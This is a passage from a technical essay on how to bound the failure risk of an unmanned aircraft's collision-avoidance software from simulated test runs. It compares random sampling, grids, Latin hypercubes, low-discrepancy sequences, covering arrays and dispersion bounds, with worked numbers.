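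Some alternatives to plain random sampling do at least as well. If the tester splits the cube into N boxes of equal volume and draws one scenario at random from each, the miss probability is the product of $(1-v_i)$ over all boxes, where $v_i$ is the share of box *i* that fails. These shares average *p*, and the product is largest when they are all equal, so the miss probability is never above $(1-p)^N$. It is zero if the failure region fills any box completely. A fixed list of scenarios can guarantee a hit on every sufficiently large box-shaped region, though not on regions of arbitrary shape.

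### Volume under which distribution?

"Volume" has so far meant a share of the cube, because the tester drew scenarios uniformly. In general, *p* is the probability that a single draw lands in the failure region, so it changes when the tester draws scenarios differently, even if the aircraft stays the same.

Suppose half of all real intruders fly level at a standard cruising speed. In the cube, these encounters take up 1% of the range of climb rates and 1% of the range of speeds. Suppose the software fails against them when they approach from a certain tenth of the possible bearings. This failure region fills 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001%, of the cube, and 10,000 uniform draws miss it 90% of the time. The claim that less than 0.03% of the cube fails would be true. But if real intruders come from all bearings equally often, the aircraft fails in 5% of its encounters. A tester drawing from real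 traffic would have a 95% chance of finding the problem in 59 runs.

Conversely, draws from traffic can miss failure regions that uniform draws would probably find. Suppose the software fails whenever the intruder's climb rate and the sensor delay are both in the top tenth of their ranges. That region fills 1% of the cube, so 299 uniform draws would probably find it. But if only one real encounter in 500 has such a steep climb and, independently, one in 200 has such a long delay, only one traffic draw in 100,000 lands in the region on average. Ten thousand traffic draws would then have about a 90% chance of missing it entirely.

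*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives figures of 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials, assuming that the trials are independent and come from the operating distribution. That assumption suits a claim about how often a system will fail in use, but not when the system is a weapon whose opponent can seek out the rare encounters.

A tester can convert a bound on failure probability from the test distribution to the service distribution if no scenario is more than K times as likely in service as in testing. The service bound is then K times the test bound. If traffic can be twice as concentrated as the uniform distribution in each of the six parameters, K can reach 2⁶ = 64, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.9%. The converted bound can therefore depend on the number of dimensions, even though the original formula does not. To limit K, the tester can toss a coin before each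 run and draw the scenario from either the uniform distribution or the traffic model. Neither distribution then makes any scenario more than twice as likely as the mixture does, so 10,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.06% under both.

When a sample contains failures, the tester can reweight them, as in importance sampling. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) weights each sampled scenario by its likelihood in operation divided by its likelihood under the sampling distribution, and uses this to estimate how often a neural network misses the runway in images from a landing aircraft. If the sample contains no failures, the weighted sum is zero under any weights, so the tester needs the upper limit K.

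What counts as "uniform" depends on the scale chosen for each parameter. If the sensor delay ranges from 0.01 to 1 second, delays below 0.1 seconds make up 9% of the range on a linear scale and 50% on a logarithmic one. A tester who states a minimum volume therefore has to state the scales too.

### Estimating the unseen from failures seen once

The formulas above start from an assumed *p*. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War and I. J. Good later published, starts from the log. The tester sorts the failures into kinds and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of them in N independent runs, the estimated probability that the next run shows a failure of an unseen kind is

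$$\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

Suppose the 60 failures in the hypothetical log fall into nine kinds, which occurred 31, 17, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four kinds occurred once, so the estimate is 4/10,000, or 0.04%.

Exactly four of the 10,000 runs show a kind of failure that appears in none of the other 9,999. Since the runs are independent, each was equally likely to come last, so on average the last run shows a new kind of failure with a probability of about 4 in 10,000. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses this version of the estimate, which counts only "interesting" items.

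The estimate can be inaccurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/N and 0.6179/N. For 10,000 runs, this means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twenty times the estimate in the example. Errors that large occur only when there are very many rare kinds of failure. With four singletons the error is probably much smaller, though still comparable with the 0.04% estimate. A tester who watches the estimate and stops once it looks low adds another error, because the estimate may be low by chance at that point. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an upper bound that remains valid no matter when the tester stops, provided that the list of failure kinds is fixed. The paper evaluates the bound by resampling 4,961 sessions from a collection called SWE-Chat,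 where the probability of each failure kind is known, so the true unseen probability can be calculated exactly.

The aircraft's actual log contains no failures, so $f_1$ and the estimate are both zero, which doesn't prove safety. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) addresses this problem by sorting passing runs as well. It treats software testing as an ecological survey in which each distinct behavior of the program is a species. If no failure has occurred, every kind of failure is among the undiscovered species, so the probability of discovering any new species is an upper bound on the probability of failure. The aircraft's tester could sort runs by the sequence of maneuvers that the software commanded. If 25 sequences occurred only once, the estimated upper bound would be 0.25%. That is about eight times the 0.03% from the zero-failure formula, and it's only an estimate. Coarse sorting can also make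 the estimate too low. If every run fell into one of three common sequences, the estimate would be zero again, although a failure could still occur in an encounter with a familiar sequence.

The estimate also goes wrong when one run can display many species at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth run is the first to enter a long branch of the code. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and $f_1/N$ becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this method cut the median error to a fifth of its previous size.

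That error is on the cautious side, but adaptive search produces errors in the dangerous direction. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, and many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Ten minutes into one such run on an image-processing library, Böhme's method forecast that 71.7% of the program's statements would be covered after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributed the error to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling, but still judged the estimators reasonably accurate overall and expected the bias to shrink with time. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators built for independent sampling "systematically and substantially" underestimate the remaining risk in an adaptive campaign. The campaign might have to run for orders of magnitude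 longer to reach the risk level they report.

Even a perfect Good–Turing estimate, like any failure probability, would give only the total probability of all unseen failures, not the number of regions that share it. Chao1, an ecological estimator of the number of species, adds roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number already seen, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here that is 16/4, which suggests at least four more kinds of failure. Böhme describes the result as a lower bound. There can be no matching upper bound without a minimum volume, because any number of regions can exist if they are small enough.

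### When do two failures belong to one region?

Counting kinds of failure requires a way to tell them apart. By definition, two failing scenarios belong to the same failure region if a path of failing scenarios connects them, but a black-box tester cannot test every scenario on a path. If the tester runs a hundred scenarios along the straight line between two failures and all of them fail, a narrow gap of passing scenarios might still separate the two regions, just as a search that finds no failures can miss a small failure region. If one of the hundred passes, the two failures may still belong to one region that bends around it.

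If the tester assumes that each failure region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then one passing test on the line between two failures proves that they belong to separate regions. Assuming a limit on how fast the margin changes could prove that closely spaced failures belong to the same region, by ruling out gaps between them.

Most testers instead sort failures by a rule, such as which maneuver the aircraft was attempting or which part of the code was running. The estimates then apply to the kinds of failure the rule defines, which need not match the connected regions. Böhme requires the rule to put the same input in the same class every time. The tester must also choose the rule before seeing the sample. This excludes clusters like those of Sorokin and colleagues, which depend on the failures the searches found. With a rule fixed in advance,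 the all-regions bound also works for kinds, because at most 1/*p* kinds can each have a probability of *p* or more.

The all-regions guarantee doesn't require the tester to recognize the regions. With 95% confidence, the 60 failures include at least one from every region above 0.1%, even if nobody can say which failure came from which region. But developers have to investigate all 60 to get the benefit of the guarantee. If they have nine kinds of failure on their list, they will be tempted to examine only one run of each. When one kind covers two regions with different causes, they may repair the first and never look at the second, even though the log contains a failing run from it.

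## Assuming a minimum width for failure regions

A minimum volume doesn't limit a failure region's shape, so the region could be a thin sheet that winds between the tests on any fixed list. Suppose instead that every failure region contains a cube of side *s*, with its edges parallel to the parameter axes. This *minimum width* rules out thin sheets and threads. The tester can then choose every scenario in advance and be certain of hitting every failure region, whereas random sampling offers only a high probability of doing so. However, each added parameter multiplies the number of runs needed.

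### Tests that leave no gap of width *s*

For this argument, the distance between two scenarios is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Two encounters that differ only by 0.1 in speed and 0.3 in bearing are 0.3 apart. Under this distance, a ball of radius *r* is a cube of side 2*r*.

The dispersion *h* is the distance from the most isolated scenario in the cube to its nearest test:

$$h = \max_{x}\, \min_{i}\, \lVert x - x_i \rVert_\infty,$$

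where *x* ranges over the scenario space and $x_i$ over the tests.

Any failure region of width *s* or more contains a cube of side *s*. The center of that cube is a scenario, so some test lies within *h* of it. If *h* is below *s*/2, that test lies inside the cube and fails. A clean log with a dispersion below *s*/2 therefore proves that no failure region of width *s* or more exists. If *h* is exactly *s*/2, the test may land on a face of the cube, but the result still holds if the faces belong to the failure region. We assume from here on that they do.

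The proof doesn't require the failure region to exist before the tester picks the tests. An opponent who has read the whole list can't fit a region of width *s* between them, and the tester can rerun the same list on every new version of the software. But the assumption has to hold for each version, and a patch that repairs only small areas around the failing tests can break it, because the remaining failure region may no longer contain a whole cube of side *s*.

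### How few tests can do this

Every scenario lies within *h* of some test, so if the tester draws a cube of side 2*h* around each of the N tests, these cubes together cover the whole scenario space. Each has volume $(2h)^d$, and the scenario space has volume 1. Hence

$$N(2h)^d \ge 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \ge \tfrac{1}{2}N^{-1/d}.$$

A regular grid reaches this limit. The tester divides each parameter's range into $k$ equal slices and puts one test at the center of each of the $k^d$ cells. Every scenario is then within $1/(2k)$ of the center of its cell. LaValle (2020) calls this a Sukharev grid in *Making good grids* and gives an example with nine points in a square, where each coordinate is 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6 and the dispersion is 1/6.

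Most budgets N aren't perfect d-th powers, and for those LaValle gives a sharper limit, $1/(2\lfloor N^{1/d}\rfloor)$, where the brackets mean rounding down. With six parameters and 10,000 runs, the sixth root of N is 4.64, which rounds down to 4, so the dispersion can't go below 0.125. A grid of 4⁶ = 4,096 runs already achieves 0.125.

The other 5,904 runs can't bring the dispersion below 0.125. There are 15,625 scenarios whose coordinates are all 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and any two of them are at least 0.25 apart. If the dispersion were below 0.125, each of these scenarios would have a test less than 0.125 away. No test can be that close to two of them, so the tester would need at least 15,625 tests. The best possible dispersion is therefore the same for any number of runs from 4,096 to 15,624, and the tester can put the spare runs anywhere.

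The condition on *h* is sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary. A failure region can't extend outside the scenario space, so the gaps at the edges can be wider. Placing the four values of each parameter at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 lets the same 4,096 runs hit every cube of side 0.2, rather than only those of side 0.25 or more, but it raises the dispersion to 0.2 because the corners are farther from any test. No design of 10,000 runs can guarantee hitting every cube of a given side below 0.2, since 15,625 separate cubes of that size fit in the scenario space. The examples below use the centered grid because its lower dispersion keeps every scenario within a shorter distance of a test.

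### What each extra parameter costs

To guarantee a width of 0.1, a centered grid needs ten values of each parameter, or $10^d$ runs for $d$ parameters. Cheng and Kumar find the same kind of growth in *Sampling-based Falsification and Verification of Controllers for Continuous Dynamic Systems*, where they use limits on dispersion to verify controllers. The number of samples they need is on the order of the range divided by the dispersion, raised to the power of the dimension.

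| Parameters | Grid runs, cubes 0.1 wide | Time at one second per run | Round pockets 0.1 across: lower limit for any design | Round pockets 0.1 across: centered grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.7 minutes | 128 | 225 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 32,000 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 11.6 days | 12 million | 244 million |
| 8 | 100 million | 3.2 years | 6.3 billion | 500 billion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 317 years | 4 trillion | 1,100 trillion |

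Running a thousand simulators in parallel would cut the search from 317 years to about four months, but adding three more parameters would bring it back to 317 years.

The last two columns use straight-line distance and assume that each failure region contains a ball instead of a cube. A ball 0.1 across fills 79% of a cube of side 0.1 in two dimensions, but only 8% in six and 0.25% in ten. The same volume count, with the ball's volume in place of $(2h)^d$, gives the lower limit for a dispersion of 0.05.

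The grid does much worse than this limit. The scenario farthest from any test is now a corner where cells meet, and *Deterministic Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2015) gives its distance to the nearest test as $(\sqrt{d}/2)\,N^{-1/d}$. The tester therefore needs $10\sqrt{d}$ values of each parameter, rounded up, instead of ten. Better arrangements exist, but according to LaValle, the problem of finding the best one is unsolved for most numbers of points even in three dimensions.

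### Why the volume formula seemed to escape this

Under the minimum-volume assumption, the number of runs didn't depend on the dimension. The two results are consistent because one fixes the failure region's volume and the other fixes its width. A cube that fills 0.03% of the scenario space spans 1.7% of each parameter's range in two dimensions, 26% in six and 44% in ten. A tester who rules out failure regions of that volume in ten dimensions has ruled out cubes that wide, but has learned very little about smaller ones.

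If the tester holds the width at 0.1 instead, the cube's volume falls from 1% of the space in two dimensions to one ten-billionth in ten dimensions. Random sampling would need about 30 billion runs for a 95% chance of hitting one particular cube of that width, three times as many as the grid needs to hit every such cube.

### The aircraft: a grid or random draws

If the unmanned aircraft passes all 4,096 runs on a centered grid, no failure region has a width of 0.25 or more. Any failure region the grid missed contains no block of encounters that spans a quarter of the range of each of the six parameters.

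Random draws give a weaker result for regions of this shape. A cube of side 0.25 fills 0.024% of the scenario space, so 10,000 draws miss it 8.7% of the time, and the tester needs about 12,300 draws to reduce that to 5%. Ten thousand draws leave about 356 of the grid's 4,096 cells empty on average. Hitting every cell with 95% probability takes about 46,000 draws, by the formula for finding every region.

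Even placing one random test in every cell proves less than the grid does. The test can fall anywhere in its cell, so only a failure region that contains a whole cell is sure to be hit, and that takes a width of 0.5.

But the grid can miss a large failure region if the assumption is false. If the sensor delay runs from 0.01 to 1 second, the four values on the grid are about 0.13, 0.38, 0.63 and 0.88 seconds. Suppose the software mishandles every encounter with a delay between 0.39 and 0.62 seconds, perhaps because readings then arrive out of step with its update cycle. This failure region fills 23% of the cube, but its width is 0.23, just below the assumed minimum, and all 4,096 runs miss it. Twenty random draws would have had a 99.5% chance of finding it.

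The grid can also miss a round failure region in the middle of the cube that is up to 0.61 across and fills up to 0.43% of the volume. Ten thousand random draws would almost certainly hit one that large.

A tester with 10,000 runs can use both methods, putting 4,096 runs on the grid and drawing the remaining 5,904 independently. If all pass, the grid rules out every failure region 0.25 wide, and the random draws show with 95% confidence that less than 0.051% of the cube fails. Reserving 5,904 runs for random draws doesn't weaken the grid's guarantee, because those runs couldn't have lowered the dispersion.

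### Latin hypercubes and low-discrepancy sequences

Testers often use designs that avoid both the regular rows of a grid and the chance clusters of random sampling. In a *Latin hypercube*, the tester divides each parameter's range into N equal slices and arranges N tests so that every slice of every parameter contains exactly one. With 10,000 runs, the design is certain to hit any failure that depends on only one parameter, if the failing band is at least two slices wide, or 0.02% of the range. These runs would hit the fault in the sensor delay more than two thousand times.

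The definition guarantees very little about combinations of parameters. A tester could satisfy it by placing all 10,000 tests along the diagonal of the cube, where every coordinate has the same value. No test would combine a speed in the lower half of its range with a climb rate in the upper half, which would leave a quarter of the scenario space untested. Testers avoid this by pairing the slices at random, but the protection against such gaps is then again only probabilistic.

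Low-discrepancy sequences are fixed lists of points that stay evenly spread as more points are used. *Low-discrepancy sampling methods* sorts the methods into Halton and Hammersley points, nets and related sequences, and lattices. A Halton sequence uses a different base for each parameter. Writing the run number in that base, reversing its digits and putting them after "0." gives the parameter's coordinate. In base 2, run number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8.

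With six parameters, the usual bases are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Cutting the first range into halves, the next into thirds and so on up to thirteenths splits the cube into 30,030 boxes, and any 30,030 consecutive runs put exactly one test in each. After 10,000 runs, two thirds of the boxes are still empty. The proof therefore guarantees little for so few runs, but the tester can measure the actual gaps.

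A sequence is more practical than a grid because the tester can stop after any run, whereas the full six-dimensional grid jumps from 4,096 runs to 15,625. But the number of runs needed to reach a given dispersion still grows exponentially with the dimension. *Dispersion bounds* (LaValle, 2020) explains that the best possible dispersion of $N$ points in a $d$-dimensional cube shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. A better sequence improves only the constant factor, although that may matter a great deal to someone paying for the runs.

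### Scoring a campaign that has already run

Many testers have a log of runs that were not placed on a grid and want to measure how well those runs fill the cube. An easy way is to divide the cube into $k^d$ equal cells and report the share that contain a test. If every cell contains a test, no failure region of width 2/*k* is undiscovered. A score of 95% does not guarantee this, because the empty cells may be adjacent.

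In high dimensions the score is usually tiny, so one variant takes logarithms of both counts to make it more readable. Ten slices in each of ten dimensions give 10 billion cells. If the tests occupy 10,000 of them, this variant gives a score of 40%, even though the tests have reached only one cell in a million.

*Star discrepancy* is another common score. The tester compares the share of the tests that fall in a box with the box's share of the volume. The star discrepancy D* is the largest difference over all boxes, which in the usual definition have one corner at the origin. For 100 points, Dang's *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives values of 0.048 for a Faure sequence, 0.05 for a Halton sequence and 0.1 for ordinary pseudo-random points. Corso and colleagues use 1 − D* as a coverage score.

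This score measures how evenly the tests are spread, and it can rank designs in the wrong order for a completeness claim. On the aircraft's 4,096-run grid, the box from 0 to 0.875 in every parameter contains all the tests but only 45% of the volume. The grid's coverage score is therefore at most 45%, although no set of 4,096 tests has a lower dispersion. The same number of random draws would typically score above 90%.

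A low discrepancy limits the size of gaps, but only weakly. In d dimensions, a cube that contains no tests has a volume of at most D, the discrepancy taken over all boxes, wherever their corners are, so its side is at most $D^{1/d}$. *Relating dispersion and discrepancy* (LaValle, 2020) gives the same expression as an upper limit on dispersion. For D = 0.05, the limit is 0.22 in two dimensions and 0.61 in six.

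*A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) uses star discrepancy to report about 52% coverage for the simulated operating points of a chemical plant. If this figure is 1 − D*, some box's share of the points differs from its share of the volume by about 48 percentage points. The figure doesn't mean that the simulations have covered 52% of the possible operating conditions.

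"Dispersion" has at least three meanings in this literature. *A lower bound for the dispersion on the torus* (2015) credits Hlawka with the original definition, the radius of the largest empty ball, but uses the term for the volume of the largest empty box. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines it as the largest distance from any test to the nearest other test. Under that definition, running every scenario twice would give a dispersion of zero, the best possible value.

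### The largest empty box

*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a framework for simulated driving tests, measures coverage of continuous parameters such as fog density by the largest box that contains no tests. This measure suits a tester who believes that failure regions are boxes of some minimum volume but doesn't want to assume they are equally wide in every parameter.

Any N tests leave an empty box with a volume of at least 1/(N + 1), because if the cube is cut into N + 1 equal slabs, at least one contains no test. Trödler, Volec and Vybíral (2025), in *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families*, quote an improved lower bound of 5/(4(N + 5)), or 0.0125% for 10,000 runs. *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set* (2015) shows that the lower bound also grows with the number of parameters, *d*, at least roughly as fast as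 the logarithm of *d*. This is much slower than the exponential growth for cubes of fixed width.

Grids perform poorly by this measure. The aircraft's grid leaves an empty slab that fills 25% of the cube. In two dimensions, a grid of 25 points leaves an empty box that covers 1/5 of the square, while *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) constructs a set of 32 points whose largest empty box covers 1/16. Removing any one of those 32 points opens an empty box that covers 1/8.

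Random draws do better than a grid here but worse than the best designs. *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points* (2019) uses a result on random points on a circle, which implies that the widest gap between 10,000 random values of a single parameter averages 0.098% of the range. The largest empty box is therefore at least that big on average. This is consistent with the claim that less than 0.03% of the cube fails, because although the sample is bound to have larger gaps somewhere, a failure region that existed before the draws is unlikely to fit inside one.

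A counting argument limits the gaps from above. Each face of a largest empty box touches either a test or a wall of the cube, so the tests and walls define at most $((N+1)(N+2)/2)^d$ candidate boxes. A candidate of volume *v* is empty only if all the other tests miss it. The chance that any empty box of volume *v* or more exists is then at most

$$\left(\frac{(N+1)(N+2)}{2}\right)^{d}(1-v)^{N-2d}.$$

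With 95% probability, the aircraft's 10,000 independent random draws in six dimensions hit every box whose volume *v* is at least about 1.1% of the space, including every cube at least 0.47 wide. In ten dimensions, the threshold is only 1.8%. Because the result covers all boxes of sufficient volume at once, it applies even to a box-shaped failure region that someone introduces after seeing the tests.

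### Computing the widest gap

The tester can look for the widest gap between the tests in a particular log without running the simulator again. Exact methods exist for two dimensions, but the problem becomes hard as the dimension rises. The tester can instead lay a fine grid of probe points over the cube and compute the distance from each probe to its nearest test. With *m* probes along each axis, placed at the centers of their cells, every scenario is within 1/(2*m*) of a probe, so the dispersion is at most the largest distance found plus 1/(2*m*).

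With *m* = 20, this takes 64 million probes in six dimensions and gives the dispersion to within 0.025. In ten dimensions, the same precision takes about 10 trillion. The tester can use random probes instead, but the largest distance they find is only a lower limit on the dispersion, so they can reveal a wide gap left by a campaign but can't rule one out.

The best achievable dispersion of the six-parameter cube doesn't improve between 4,096 and 15,624 runs, so a plateau in dispersion would be a misleading reason to stop testing. Corso and colleagues describe a rule of stopping once additional runs barely improve the coverage score, but they intend it for spaces in which some states are unreachable and coverage can therefore never approach 1.

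### Changing the scale of a parameter

Like a minimum volume, a minimum width depends on the scale chosen for each parameter. On a linear scale, a quarter of the range of sensor delays is about 0.25 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, a quarter of the range covers a factor of 3.2, and the four grid values become roughly 0.018, 0.056, 0.18 and 0.56 seconds.

A fault at all delays between 0.02 and 0.07 seconds covers 27% of the logarithmic range, so the logarithmic grid hits it. The same fault covers only 5% of the linear range, and the linear grid misses it because it has no test below 0.13 seconds. A fault between 0.6 and 0.85 seconds is hit by the linear grid at 0.63 seconds but missed by the logarithmic grid, which has no test in that band. Both grids have a dispersion of 0.125 in their own coordinates.

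Widening a range has a similar effect. If the tester doubles the range of starting distances and keeps four values, the grid guarantees only half the precision in meters. Restoring the original precision takes eight values, which doubles the number of runs to 8,192.

The tester can also choose a different number of values for each parameter. Cheng and Kumar suggest rescaling to concentrate on directions in which a system changes fast rather than those in which it changes slowly. Cutting the aircraft's cube into 10,000 boxes, as under the uniformity hypothesis, and testing the center of each would hit any failure region containing a box 0.2 wide in four parameters and 0.25 wide in the other two. If the tester has reason to think failures are broad in bearing but narrow in sensor delay, the same 10,000 tests could instead use two values for bearing, ten for delay, five for each of three other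 parameters and four for the last. That grid would hit any failure region containing a box that spans half the bearings, a tenth of the delays and a quarter of each other range. Its delay values are about 0.1 seconds apart, compared with about 0.25 seconds on the 4,096-run grid.

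## Assuming that failures depend on few parameters

The aircraft's 4,096-run grid includes only 16 combinations of speed and sensor delay, each run 256 times with different settings of the other four parameters. If a failure depends on speed and delay alone, 255 of every 256 runs are repeats, and the tester would have done better to try more speeds and delays.

A grid includes every combination of parameter values, so its size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A tester can avoid running many of these combinations by assuming that a failure needs only a few parameters to take particular values, or that changing some parameters in one direction always makes the outcome worse.

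### Every combination of a few parameters

Suppose a failure occurs whenever some *t* parameters take particular values, regardless of the others. One run with those *t* values finds it. The tester doesn't know which parameters matter, so the list of runs has to contain every combination of values for every choice of *t* parameters. Such a list is called a *covering array*. For three on-off parameters and *t* = 2, four of the eight possible runs are enough. The runs 000, 011, 101 and 110 work because they include all four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) for every pair of parameters.

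The saving grows quickly. Take a test plan with 20 parameters of four values each, such as the type of weather or the sensor mode. Trying everything means 4²⁰ runs, about 1.1 trillion, or 35,000 years at one second per run. A random run contains any given combination of *t* values with probability $4^{-t}$. In general, with *d* parameters of *v* values each, there are $\binom{d}{t}v^t$ combinations to hit, and adding up the chances of missing each gives a sufficient number of random runs:

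$$N \approx v^t\left(\ln\binom{d}{t} + t\ln v + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

| Parameters in the combination (*t*) | 20 parameters | 40 parameters | 200 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 | 190 | 240 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,040 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 4,350 | 5,100 | 6,780 |
| 6 | 90,000 | 108,000 | 149,000 |

These are the numbers of random runs needed for a 95% chance of covering every combination when each parameter has four values. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten increases the number of runs by at most two thirds, because it depends on *d* only through a term no larger than *t* ln *d*. The number of runs still grows exponentially, but in *t* instead of *d*.

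The 95% applies only to the draw. Before running the simulator, the tester can check by computer whether the list contains all 1.24 million four-way combinations. If it does, a log with no failures proves with certainty that no combination of four or fewer values triggers a failure by itself.

The tester can also draw a smaller random set of runs, see which combinations it missed and add one run for each. *Minimal dispersion on the cube and the torus* (Arman and Litvak, 2024) uses this method for boxes, but it also works for combinations of parameter values. About 2,170 random runs miss some 250 of the four-way combinations on average, so roughly 2,420 runs are enough to cover them all.

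A tester who accepts 95% confidence when no run fails needs fewer runs. A failure triggered by four values occupies 1/256 of all scenarios, so the minimum-volume formula gives 766 random runs. The larger numbers apply if the tester wants certainty, or expects some runs to fail and wants to find every other trigger too.

### The aircraft's 10,000 runs, rearranged

The aircraft's parameters are continuous, so the tester first cuts each range into slices. Number the six parameters *j* = 0 to 5 and the slices of each range 0 to 96. For every pair of whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 96, make one run in which parameter *j* sits at the center of slice

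$$a + jb \pmod{97}.$$

Because 97 is prime, the slices of any two parameters determine *a* and *b*, so every pair of slices occurs in exactly one run. That takes 97² = 9,409 runs. They are certain to hit any failure that depends on just two parameters and covers at least 1.03% of each one's range. The 4,096-run grid is certain to hit such a failure only if it covers at least 25% of each range.

For failures that depend on three parameters, the tester can add a term $j^2c$ and use 19 slices. This takes 6,859 runs and is guaranteed to find any such failure with a width of at least 5.3%. The 10,000 random draws already in the log do nearly as well, though only with 95% confidence. They rule out failures with widths of at least 1.7% for two parameters, 6.7% for three and 13% for four.

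The design can miss a failure that depends on one more parameter than the tester assumed. In the 9,409 runs, the slices of the first two parameters determine the slice of the third. When starting distance and bearing are both in the lowest tenth of their ranges, relative height is always below 0.2 or above 0.9. Suppose the software fails at those distances and bearings whenever the height is between 0.2 and 0.9. This region fills 0.7% of the cube, and all 9,409 runs miss it. Ten thousand random draws would have hit it about 70 times. Drawing the 591 runs left in the budget at random would hit it at least once 98% of the time, so a tester who uses this design should probably run them too.

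### Boxes of a fixed volume

Fixing *t* in advance is awkward when a failure restricts many parameters slightly instead of a few tightly. A more flexible assumption is that every failure region contains an axis-parallel box that fills more than a fraction ε of the scenario space. The question is then how many runs it takes to leave no empty box larger than ε.

For very large boxes, the number of parameters doesn't matter. One run at the center of the cube hits every box that fills more than half of it. *A note on minimal dispersion of point sets in the unit cube* (Sosnovec, 2017) shows that for any ε above a quarter, a fixed number of runs along the diagonal hits every box that fills more than ε of the cube, in any number of dimensions. For ε = 30%, this takes at most 21 runs. The same diagonal arrangement left a quarter of the cube untested in the Latin hypercube example, which matches the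 limit on ε here.

At a quarter or below, the number of runs has to grow with *d*, as *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set* proves with a short argument:

1. For each parameter, write down run by run whether its value lies in the lower or the upper half of its range.
2. If one parameter is in the same half in every run, half of the cube is empty.
3. If two parameters have the same pattern, no run combines a low value of the first with a high value of the second, so a quarter of the cube is empty.
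4. With ℓ runs there are only $2^\ell$ patterns. Once *d* reaches $2^\ell - 1$, either step 2 or step 3 must apply.

Ten runs are too few for 1,023 parameters, because two parameters with identical columns never take different values. For the same reason, the number of runs in a covering array must grow at least logarithmically with the number of parameters.

Sosnovec's main theorem is that logarithmic growth is also enough. For any fixed ε of at most a quarter, some set of $c_\varepsilon \log d$ points hits every box larger than ε. The idea is that a large box can be short in only a few directions. Its volume is the product of its sides, so if *m* of them have length 1 − ε or less, then

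$$\varepsilon < (1-\varepsilon)^m, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad m < \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For ε = 5%, *m* is at most 58, however many dimensions the cube has. Sosnovec then restricts every coordinate to the values 0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.95. A side longer than 0.95 contains all of these values, so no run can miss the box in that direction. Each of the short sides is still longer than 0.05, so it contains at least one of the values. To hit the box, a run only has to match particular values in at most 58 parameters, and a covering array with *t* = 58 always includes such a run.

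Restricting the values is essential here. *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points* shows that uniform draws from the whole cube need a number of runs that grows in proportion to *d*. For example, a box in 1,000 dimensions that leaves out a strip next to one wall in every dimension, 0.3% of the range wide, fills 5% of the cube. A uniform draw misses this box 95% of the time because at least one of its thousand values falls in a left-out strip. A draw from Sosnovec's grid always lands in the box because it never comes that close to a wall.

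### From the theorem to a budget

Sosnovec's constant is too large to use for planning a test campaign. For ε = 1/4 it is about 450 billion, which means 800 billion runs for the aircraft's six parameters. The full grid of the values 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 also hits every one of those boxes, with only 729 points in six dimensions. Sosnovec's proof shows how the number of runs grows with *d*, and he didn't try to keep that number small.

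Ullrich and Vybíral (2017), in *An upper bound on the minimal dispersion*, count the boxes more carefully and keep the logarithm:

$$N \le 128\,\log_2 d\,\frac{(1+\log_2(1/\varepsilon))^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For six parameters and boxes of 5%, this still comes to 3.7 million runs. An older bound from *An Upper Bound of the Minimal Dispersion via Delta Covers* (Rudolf, 2017) is far more useful at this size, even though it grows in proportion to *d*. In the form that Litvak and Livshyts (2021) give in *New bounds on the minimal dispersion*, it is

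$$N \le \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{33}{\varepsilon}.$$

For boxes of 5%, that means about 9,000 runs with six parameters, 30,000 with 20 and 150,000 with 100. The logarithmic bound is the smaller of the two only beyond roughly 13,000 parameters. Litvak and Livshyts improve on Rudolf's rate of growth for small boxes, but with their constants the six-parameter case would require 27,000 runs.

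Rudolf replaces the infinitely many large boxes with a finite list of slightly smaller ones and draws enough random points to hit them all. The counting argument for empty boxes in the previous section is similar and gives a better result for the aircraft, where about 1,740 random draws have a 95% probability of hitting every box that fills 5% of the search space.

The tester can estimate the largest empty box directly for runs already made. *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (Dumitrescu and Jiang, 2009) gives an approximation algorithm whose running time is nearly linear in the number of runs, *n*, when there are few parameters. Each further parameter multiplies the time by about log *n*.

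### How far the logarithm goes

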